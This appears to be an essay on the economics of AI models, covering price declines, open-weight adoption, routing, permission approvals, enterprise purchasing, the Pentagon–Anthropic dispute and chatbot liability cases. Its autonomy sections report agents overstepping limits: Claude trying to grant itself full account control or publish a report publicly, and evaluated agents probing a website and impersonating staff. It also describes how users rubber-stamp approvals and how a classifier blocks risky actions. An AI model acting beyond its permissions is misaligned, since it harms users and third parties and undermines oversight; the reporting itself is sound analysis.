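Prices fall fastest for the newest abilities. The price of achieving a given score drops 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reaches it, and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

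How fast prices fall also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. Models that score well on benchmarks can also fall short on real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which six leading models tried real tasks from the group's own staff, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A buyer still has to pay someone to check and repair the results, and the cost of that labor doesn't fall as fast as the price of AI.

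*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant while the price of any given level of ability fell sharply, which suggests that customers kept switching to better models instead of simply paying less.

### Cheap models' share of use

Demirer and colleagues used data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they consistently handled less than 30 percent of the tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025) found much the same and estimated that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1 percent of the market. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so other buyers were probably even slower to switch to cheaper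 models.

The effect of price depends on what buyers are comparing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when several hosts sell the same model, one that charges 10 percent less gets slightly over 10 percent more use. Across different models, *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. The expensive models also tend to be better, so this small difference doesn't show that buyers ignore price.

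Cheap models gained much faster in 2026. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. The table combines monthly figures from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*, and from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight models' share of tokens | Their share of spending |
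|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | no figure given |

In June, Anthropic's models accounted for 61 percent of spending and 32 percent of tokens. A token from Anthropic cost about 14 times as much as one from an open-weight model. At such prices, a business can move most of its text to cheap models and still spend most of its budget on expensive ones.

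The customers who switched were also a minority. Only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). But one company's decision can move a lot of text. 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* reports that the startup Lindy switched all its traffic from Claude to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in June, expecting to save millions of dollars within months. Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025 to a peak of 46 percent.

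Shares on OpenRouter can change a lot within days. Chinese models handled 111 of the 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That is 53 percent, down from about 61 percent a week earlier.

Some models keep their early customers even when cheaper models appear. *State of AI* followed groups of people who had started using a model in the same month. About 40 percent of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. According to the study, each model was the first to handle certain jobs, so these early customers built their software around it. People who adopt a model at launch may also be more committed to begin with. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had such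 a loyal group. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, perhaps after finding that no other model was as good for the money.

Cheap models are used more for some kinds of work than for others. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers relied on models close to the best available, while much weaker ones dominated translation and role-play. In July 2026, DeepSeek more than tripled its share of personal-assistant work on Vercel's gateway, mostly by taking share from Google. Perhaps these tasks need less intelligence. Some buyers may also be saving money by accepting worse results without noticing, because the tests that catch broken code have no equivalent for a translated letter that has become slightly ruder.

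### Routing and unnoticed errors

A program called a router can choose the model or host for each request. The simplest kind keeps the model fixed and looks for the cheapest or fastest host. Another kind estimates how hard each request is, then sends easy ones to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large, expensive one. An earlier edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average.

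Suppose the large model costs 10 cents a request and the small one costs 1 cent. Both get 2 percent of easy requests wrong. On hard requests the large model still gets 2 percent wrong, but the small one gets 12 percent wrong. If four-fifths of the requests are easy and the router sorts them perfectly, the average cost is 2.8 cents instead of 10, and the error rate stays at 2 percent. If the router mistakes a quarter of the hard requests for easy ones, the results are:

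cost per request = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.35 cents

error rate = 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12% = 2.5%

The router's mistakes lower the company's bill. A manager who spot-checks 200 answers a month would find, on average, four errors with perfect sorting and five with the faulty router, and would have no reason to suspect a problem. The company would need to check about 14,000 answers from each system to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

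In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had put AI agents to work. Fifteen had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Mistakes by an agent that handled insurance approvals came to light only through later financial losses or delays for patients. The teams were not especially keen to save money on models, though. Seventeen used closed models, often the strongest available, and teams explained that the running cost was negligible compared with the pay of doctors or senior engineers.

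The people who get lower quality from a cheaper model are often not the ones who save money. A business that builds an app pays for the model, and its customers may never learn that it has switched.

Selection for low price can favor or work against a human-friendly disposition, because it discourages anything that uses tokens. Buyers who pay by use have a reason to get rid of elaborate compliments, which use extra tokens. But checking a sum or asking what the user meant also uses tokens, and accuracy collapsed in the simulated market that charged for them. Falling prices can also help by making it affordable to have a second model review the first one's work.

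### What approvals cost and prevent

An agent that works longer without approval saves its user's attention. Suppose a task involves 20 approvals, each of which takes three minutes, including the time needed to stop other work, read the request and find one's place again. Together they take an hour. If the user values that hour at $60, the approvals are worthwhile only if:

r × p × c > $60

Here p is the chance that the agent attempts a serious error during the task, c is the loss the error would cause, and r is the chance that the user catches it.

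People may catch few such errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

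| Cost of the error | Approvals pay if the chance of error exceeds (user catches all errors) | Approvals pay if the chance of error exceeds (user catches 13.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 10% | 74% |
| $6,000 | 1% | 7.4% |
| $60,000 | 0.1% | 0.74% |

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. But real users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, though Anthropic suspects that many people approve them without reading. Users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, so reviewing one plan carefully may be more useful than responding to 20 permission requests.

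The calculation changes if other people bear part of the cost. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a $6,000 error that the user would catch when asked for approval, and 90 percent of the cost would fall on the user's customers. The approvals would prevent $120 of expected harm, but only $12 of that harm would fall on the user, so a self-interested user would skip them.

### How much autonomy people grant

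Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often people let Claude Code act without asking, at a time when it still asked before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for problems. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust an agent are likely to stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

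The longest 0.1 percent of turns, or stretches of unattended work, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout. Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the increase, because it was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out.

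Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A human appeared to be involved in 73 percent of them, which is probably an overestimate. Another 0.8 percent looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical.

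By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a separate AI system called a classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones. It stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps too. Users who approved the old permission requests without reading them thus helped change the product for everyone, including users who had read them.

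Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Early adopters may have been more productive anyway. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent and benefits when customers leave it running.

Outside programming, companies have been more cautious. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and focused on 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the systems whose builders answered the question, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Human checking was the most common way to evaluate results, used by 74 percent of respondents, though only 31 answered that question. Sixteen of the 20 teams they interviewed gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks, and only one let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment.

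Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, so companies may well allow more autonomy now. But the reason for their caution remains. The teams gave up some capability for reliability because most of their agents did work that nobody can check quickly. Programs are easier to test, and software work made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample. Buyers therefore seem to reward autonomy mainly where they can easily find out what went wrong.

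### Autonomy beyond what the user allowed

An agent told to work all night is still under its user's control unless it gives itself extra powers, which can happen even in a ten-second run. Anthropic describes two internal cases. In one, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the account. In the other, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked both actions.

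To measure such behavior, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all these sessions, so the rates in ordinary use are presumably much lower. People who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work, but the comparison suggests that users can give an agent more autonomy without getting more behavior that exceeds their permission, provided something else checks its actions.

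Demand for autonomy could favor part of a human-friendly disposition. Someone who leaves an agent alone for hours needs it to stay within its instructions and report honestly on what it did. But companies can most easily measure how many tasks an agent finishes and how rarely it stops to ask. An agent can improve on both measures by working around an obstacle it should have reported. In Anthropic's February study, 11 percent of the pauses Claude Code initiated were requests for approval before acting. A company that chose the version with the fewest pauses would probably lose some of these requests along with the needless pauses. It could reduce the risk by counting any action beyond the user's permission as a failure, even if the task succeeded.

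Buyers can also punish only the overreach that affects them. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, agents in another organization's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. Epoch AI was not the customer, so it could not respond by canceling a subscription.

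## What business and government buyers select for

A business can check an AI much more thoroughly than most individual users do before relying on it. Suppose a water company wants an AI to answer customers' billing questions. In an orderly purchase, staff try several models on the company's own tasks, security specialists and lawyers review the finalists, and the company signs a contract with one seller. Staff then monitor the answers, and when the contract runs out, managers decide whether to renew it.

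### From trial to renewal

The trial might consist of 300 past questions to which the staff know the answers. If a model makes a certain error in a fraction f of conversations, its chance of getting through n conversations without that error is:

chance of a clean trial = (1 − f)ⁿ

If a buyer tries a model on about 300 customer questions, a model that invents a charge in one answer out of 50 has only a 0.2 percent chance of making no such error. But a model that reveals another customer's details once in 10,000 conversations has a 97 percent chance of not doing so in the trial. The buyer's staff can also test whether the model follows instructions, such as never promising a refund, but only in the situations they think of.

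Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) at the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 American decision-makers and found that 47 percent of AI deals led to everyday use, compared with 25 percent for ordinary business software. Menlo, which invests in Anthropic and several other AI companies, attributes the difference to AI's immediate value. Companies may also be checking AI less strictly because they are in a hurry to adopt it.

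Security and legal reviewers can reject an excellent model because of where the company's data would go, how long the seller would keep it or who could read it. Data retention terms can matter more than test scores, according to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that in August the economist Ara Kharazian partly blamed such terms for weak demand for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had told customers that it had to keep their data for 30 days. But reviewers mostly read documents, and they can't learn from those whether the model would give a customer's address to a caller pretending to be her.

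The contract can limit what the seller does with data and require the seller to give notice before replacing the model. It can also settle who pays for failures, but only those that the two sides can define and prove.

Monitoring can catch errors that were too rare to appear in the trial, but it depends heavily on complaints, and a customer who gets a plausible wrong answer and overpays by $4 may never complain. Many organizations also know little about the AI they run. In a September survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), only 10 percent said their finance team had reviewed a figure for the return on their AI infrastructure, and 27 percent of those who answered couldn't say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

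A company deciding whether to renew has to weigh the model's faults against the trouble of replacing it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47 percent of respondents to an October survey said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Of these, 70 percent said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13 percent said it took almost no effort. In a survey by IBM, which sells AI services to such companies, about 70 percent of executives said they would find it hard to change their main AI vendor or model (クラウド Watch, *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査*, 2026).

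If replacing the water company's model costs $40,000, and the company handles 100,000 conversations a year and loses $20 on each error, then a replacement pays for itself within a year only if it lowers the error rate by more than:

40,000 / (100,000 × 20) = 2 percentage points

A model that gets 5 percent of answers wrong can therefore survive against a rival that gets 3.5 percent wrong.

Some purchases skip most of these steps. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27 percent of spending on AI applications begins with individual employees instead of executives, and that including people who pay with their own cards could bring the figure close to 40 percent. These purchases depend heavily on employees' first impressions, so flattery can help a product enter a business just as it helped HH win OpenAI's A/B test.

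### Reasons for changing models

Menlo has also surveyed companies about why they change models. Willison (2024) quotes the 2024 results, and heise's *Changing of the guard* reports those from a mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical leaders.

| Reason for changing models | 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 42% | 61% |
| Price | 44% | 36% |
| Security and safety (2024) or security and compliance (2025) | 46% | 22% |

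Buyers may care less about security than they used to, or they may now treat it as a minimum requirement. If every finalist meets that requirement, security can't explain which one wins, though it may be why other models never became finalists.

Surveys differ on how much price matters to buyers. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that only 11 percent of the companies it surveyed in mid-2025 had changed vendors in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same vendor, usually for better performance. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, reports that 55 percent of chief information officers have changed models at least once, mainly to cut costs. The two results are partly compatible, because Menlo's figure covers only one year and Dataiku's has no time limit.

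Reliability can also save money. PitchBook (2026) points out that a cheaper model can cost more per completed task if people have to spend time fixing its failures. Suppose model A costs 50 cents a task and fails 10 percent of the time, model B costs 10 cents and fails 15 percent of the time, and each repair costs $20:

A: 0.50 + 0.10 × 20 = $2.50

B: 0.10 + 0.15 × 20 = $3.10

Model A is the better purchase if the company notices every failure. If it notices only one failure in ten, A appears to cost 70 cents and B only 40 cents, so the company would buy B, the less reliable model, and believe it had saved money. Buyers therefore reward reliability only to the extent that they can detect failures and have to pay for them.

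### Which companies lead

Two investment firms have estimated AI companies' shares of the business market, and each found that a company it invests in was ahead. Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on language models in 2025 and OpenAI 27 percent. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 executives for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 percent. Both firms disclose their investments. Differences between their samples could explain much of the gap. Menlo included startups, while Wang and colleagues covered only companies with at least $500 million in revenue and left out startups that make coding tools.

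Payment records don't depend on executives remembering correctly what they buy. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and handles companies' bills, counts how many of its customers pay each AI company. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the results for October. Ramp's sample contains more than 85,000 American businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The table also includes a survey of AI agent platforms from *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026).

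| Buyers covered | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 495 US decision-makers, November 2025 | Estimated share of spending on models | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| 100 executives at large companies, January 2026 | Companies using its models in production | 44% | 78% | no figure given |
| 162 organizations, August 2026 | Main platform for building agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Over 85,000 US businesses, October 2026 | Businesses that paid it that month | 44.8% | 40.6% | no figure given |

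The October payments are the most recent evidence and come from by far the largest sample. That month, 6.3 percent of the businesses paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, up 2.2 points from the month before. Overall, 56.8 percent paid for some AI, so at least 28.6 percent paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Adding a second supplier is evidently much easier than replacing a model inside a working application.

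The Decoder notes that Ramp's figures show who pays, but not how much. Ramp's customers include many technology companies and few of the largest corporations. The figures also miss many Gemini users, because Google includes Gemini in its office software, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). So Anthropic has the most paying customers among businesses like those that use Ramp, but probably not among large corporations.

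Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. AI developers therefore have much more reason to satisfy these customers than to satisfy a typical business. These customers are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

### Safety record or coding ability?

Anthropic's strength in coding is a simpler explanation for its growth than its reputation for taking safety seriously, so the growth doesn't by itself show that trustworthiness sells. Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had 54 percent of the market for AI coding, compared with OpenAI's 21 percent, and Menlo traces Anthropic's rise to a model released in June 2024 that was especially good at programming. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

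Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, while OpenAI led in customer support. If buyers chose Anthropic mainly because they trusted its models, we would expect it to do well in customer support too, because a false answer there goes straight to a customer. But OpenAI's early entry into the support market may explain its lead, since large companies are slow to replace a system that works.

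Coding ability doesn't fully explain why businesses choose Anthropic. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI in February 2026, even though Kharazian considered OpenAI's coding agent roughly as good and cheaper. He suggested that Anthropic had become "cool," which is different from being trustworthy. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes frequent outages and growing dissatisfaction with Claude's results that spring, yet Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 3.8 points in April.

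Coding ability and trustworthiness also overlap. When an agent uses a software function that doesn't exist, the program fails its tests, so programmers quickly reject this behavior. They have less reason to reject an agent that is honest only about things they can check.

### When the buyer is not the person affected

Even a buyer that can recognize accurate answers may want something that harms the people who deal with the AI. Suppose the water company owes 1,000 customers a $50 refund each month, and 900 claim it when the chatbot explains it clearly, but only 700 do when the chatbot makes the process sound tiresome. The discouraging chatbot saves the company $10,000 a month at its customers' expense. It could pass the trial, the legal review and the monitoring, and look cheaper at renewal. Most customers can't respond by switching to another water company.

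These conflicts may become more common as companies use AI for more than programming. Customer support teams accounted for 13.3 percent of classified AI spending in October, up from 0.8 percent in June, according to Kharazian. Many companies want satisfied customers and would reject the second chatbot, but their customers don't make that decision.

Employees can have even less influence. An employer might want an AI to read staff messages and identify who is thinking of quitting. A model that refused would fail the employer's trial for ignoring instructions, though the staff might have chosen it because it refused. Selecting models that obey the buyer can protect people when the instruction is "never guess a dosage," but it works against them when the instruction is to pressure or watch them.

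### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Government purchasing makes this conflict more serious, because a government can use AI on people who cannot take their business elsewhere. In 2026 the US Defense Department fell out with Anthropic because the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

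Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Defense Department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. President Trump had also told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

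The department had little trouble finding other suppliers. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* adds that xAI had accepted the department's demands too. A seller's limit doesn't protect anyone from a buyer who can get the same service from a rival without that limit.

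Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results, because the government had acted under two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

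ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." The judges were partly disagreeing about what makes a supplier trustworthy. The Pentagon considered a model reliable if it would carry out any lawful order. A model that always refuses certain uses, as its maker openly said it would, is also reliable in a sense, and people who might come under surveillance could well prefer it.

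The department had grounds for concern. A refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, and the department's lawyer argued in May that Anthropic might add new limits later, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. One can also argue that an elected government should decide how its military uses AI, because voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. But Anthropic's lawyer replied that a buyer who distrusts a product can stop buying it. The designation went further and barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

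### How customers responded

Many consumers sided with Anthropic. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates that almost four times as many Americans deleted ChatGPT's app on February 28 as on the day before. Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store the same day. It had risen more than 20 places in a week and had ranked 124th in late January.

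The boycott sharply increased deletions of ChatGPT but had a much smaller effect on its total use. Its American daily users fell 13 percent that Saturday, but by Sunday they were only 2 percent below the previous week's level, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Worldwide, its daily users rose 3 percent on Monday.

Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars (CGTN, 2026), but Ramp's customers mostly ignored it. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Ramp, 2026) shows that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 16.7 to 19.5 percent in January, and Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that it rose from 24.4 percent in February to 30.6 percent in March. The monthly gains were about 3 points in January, 5 in February, 6 in March and 4 in April. If February's pace would otherwise have continued, the dispute added little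 more than one point in March. OpenAI's share was 35.2 percent in March, close to January's 35.9, so few businesses can have left it immediately over its Pentagon deal.

Defense contractors may have reacted quite differently, and Ramp's totals could easily hide Anthropic's losses among them. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, even though the ban covered only their work for the department.

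The dispute is useful evidence because it changed Anthropic's reputation without changing Claude. Researchers could compare businesses that bought Claude for programming with those that bought it for other work. A better coding model should mainly attract the first group, while a better reputation should attract both at once. Ramp began tracking spending by department in November, so it could make this comparison after the next such event.

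Experiments could separate the causes more cleanly. In a blind trial, buyers would test models on their own work without knowing who made them. If their preference for Claude disappeared, they would have been paying for its maker's reputation. In another, buyers would choose among imaginary suppliers whose coding scores, prices, error rates and safety records varied independently. Market shares can't show how much each of these matters, because there are only a few large sellers and each offers a fixed combination.

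Neither experiment would show whether buyers reward good conduct that they can't observe. An independent tester could find out by measuring how often each model invents facts, leaks data or exceeds its instructions, then publishing the results for only some models before their customers' contracts came up for renewal. If customers left the worst models with published results more often than they left equally bad models with unpublished results, that would show that buyers are willing to pay for trustworthiness once they can see it.

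## Legal liability and insurance as pressure for reliable AI

If a water company's chatbot misleads a customer about a refund, she can't cancel the company's contract for the chatbot, but she can sue. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, lets people who never chose an AI product make some of its behavior expensive. A company has a reason to remove a behavior if its expected legal costs exceed what it earns.

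### The liability calculation

Let g be what a behavior earns per user in a year, h the added chance that it seriously injures a user, p the chance that an injured person wins compensation, and A the average award. Removing the behavior pays if:

h × p × A > g

Suppose flattery earns a company an extra 20 cents per user but seriously injures one user in a million, and the average award is $5 million. At that award, the harm averages $5 per user, 25 times what the flattery earns, but the company pays only when injured people win their cases.

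| Chance that an injured person wins (p) | Expected legal cost per user | Company's net gain per user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.50 | −$2.30 |
| 10% | $0.50 | −$0.30 |
| 4% | $0.20 | $0 |
| 1% | $0.05 | $0.15 |

At 1 percent, a company with 100 million users would make $15 million a year from a behavior that injured 100 people a year.

Lawsuits cost a company money even when it wins. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that a defendant with a good legal case may still face expensive searches through its design decisions and internal tests, along with pressure to settle. If one injured person in ten sues, and each suit costs $1 million to fight, legal defense adds 10 cents to the cost per user. The company should then drop the flattery once p exceeds 2 percent instead of 4.

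A plaintiff's chance of winning can be low even if the harm is real. Suppose 10 in 100,000 users would have a psychotic episode in a given year anyway, and a chatbot's flattery raises this to 12. Flattery then causes only a sixth of the episodes. Civil plaintiffs generally have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury, so a court with only these statistics would reject every claim. Chatbot cases usually have better evidence because there is a transcript of the conversations.

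### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and involved a very small sum. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking, but the airline's staff later said they could not.

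Law360 reports that Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rivers rejected this and found negligent misrepresentation. According to Mondaq, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that he reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, gives the damages as $650.88.

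Losses from an overcharged fare are easy to prove because ticket prices show the amount, but few people go to a tribunal over $650. If an airline overcharged 1,000 customers by that amount and ten of them won their money back, it would pay about $6,500 and keep about $644,000. The ruling also has limited bearing on AI in particular. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all.

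### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices among her claims. The defendants replied that the chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protects its output as speech.

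Whether software counts as a product or a service matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, a rule called strict liability. People suing over a service usually have to prove carelessness. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In May 2025, however, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward, including those for product liability.

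Judge Conway wrote that she was not prepared to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage of the case, and she treated the app as a product only for defects in its design, not for the ideas in its conversations. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the suit, overstates the ruling when it says the court held that a chatbot's output is not protected speech.

On January 7, 2026, before a jury heard the case, Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

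### Raine v. OpenAI and the related suits

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him instructions, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. They sued OpenAI in August 2025 for strict liability and negligence. They argue that ChatGPT's design made such an outcome foreseeable and that its weak safeguards were a defect, according to Anderson Kill, another law firm.

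On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge put this case and 11 others under common management in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The request for that order described eight of the cases, including five wrongful-death suits over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The families' lawyers listed ChatGPT's alleged defects as a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and 24-hour availability. A company might keep most of these features because they bring users back.

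OpenAI supported combining the cases, while the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. Ten days later OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, so the market and the company had ended its use before any jury could reach a verdict.

Thirty-three coordinated cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, while the families argue that it is a product and that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a defect. The question was still open in early December.

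Some of the people harmed never used the chatbot, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a different one. In August 2025 a former tech worker, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother and then himself. Her estate says ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and its suit is among the coordinated cases. Soelberg's own estate is pursuing a separate federal case, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. Such claims also raise the question of how much a company must foresee. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

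States have begun to sue OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement, and also complain of bad tax advice and harm to critical thinking.

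### New rules in Europe and California

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. This settles, for the companies it covers, whether software is a product or a service. The directive applies through the member states' national laws to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

An injured person still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. These rules raise p in the liability calculation.

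The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and data loss. Companies can't use their terms of service to avoid this liability. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's, and someone couldn't claim under it because a chatbot made them lonelier or more gullible, unless it also made them ill.

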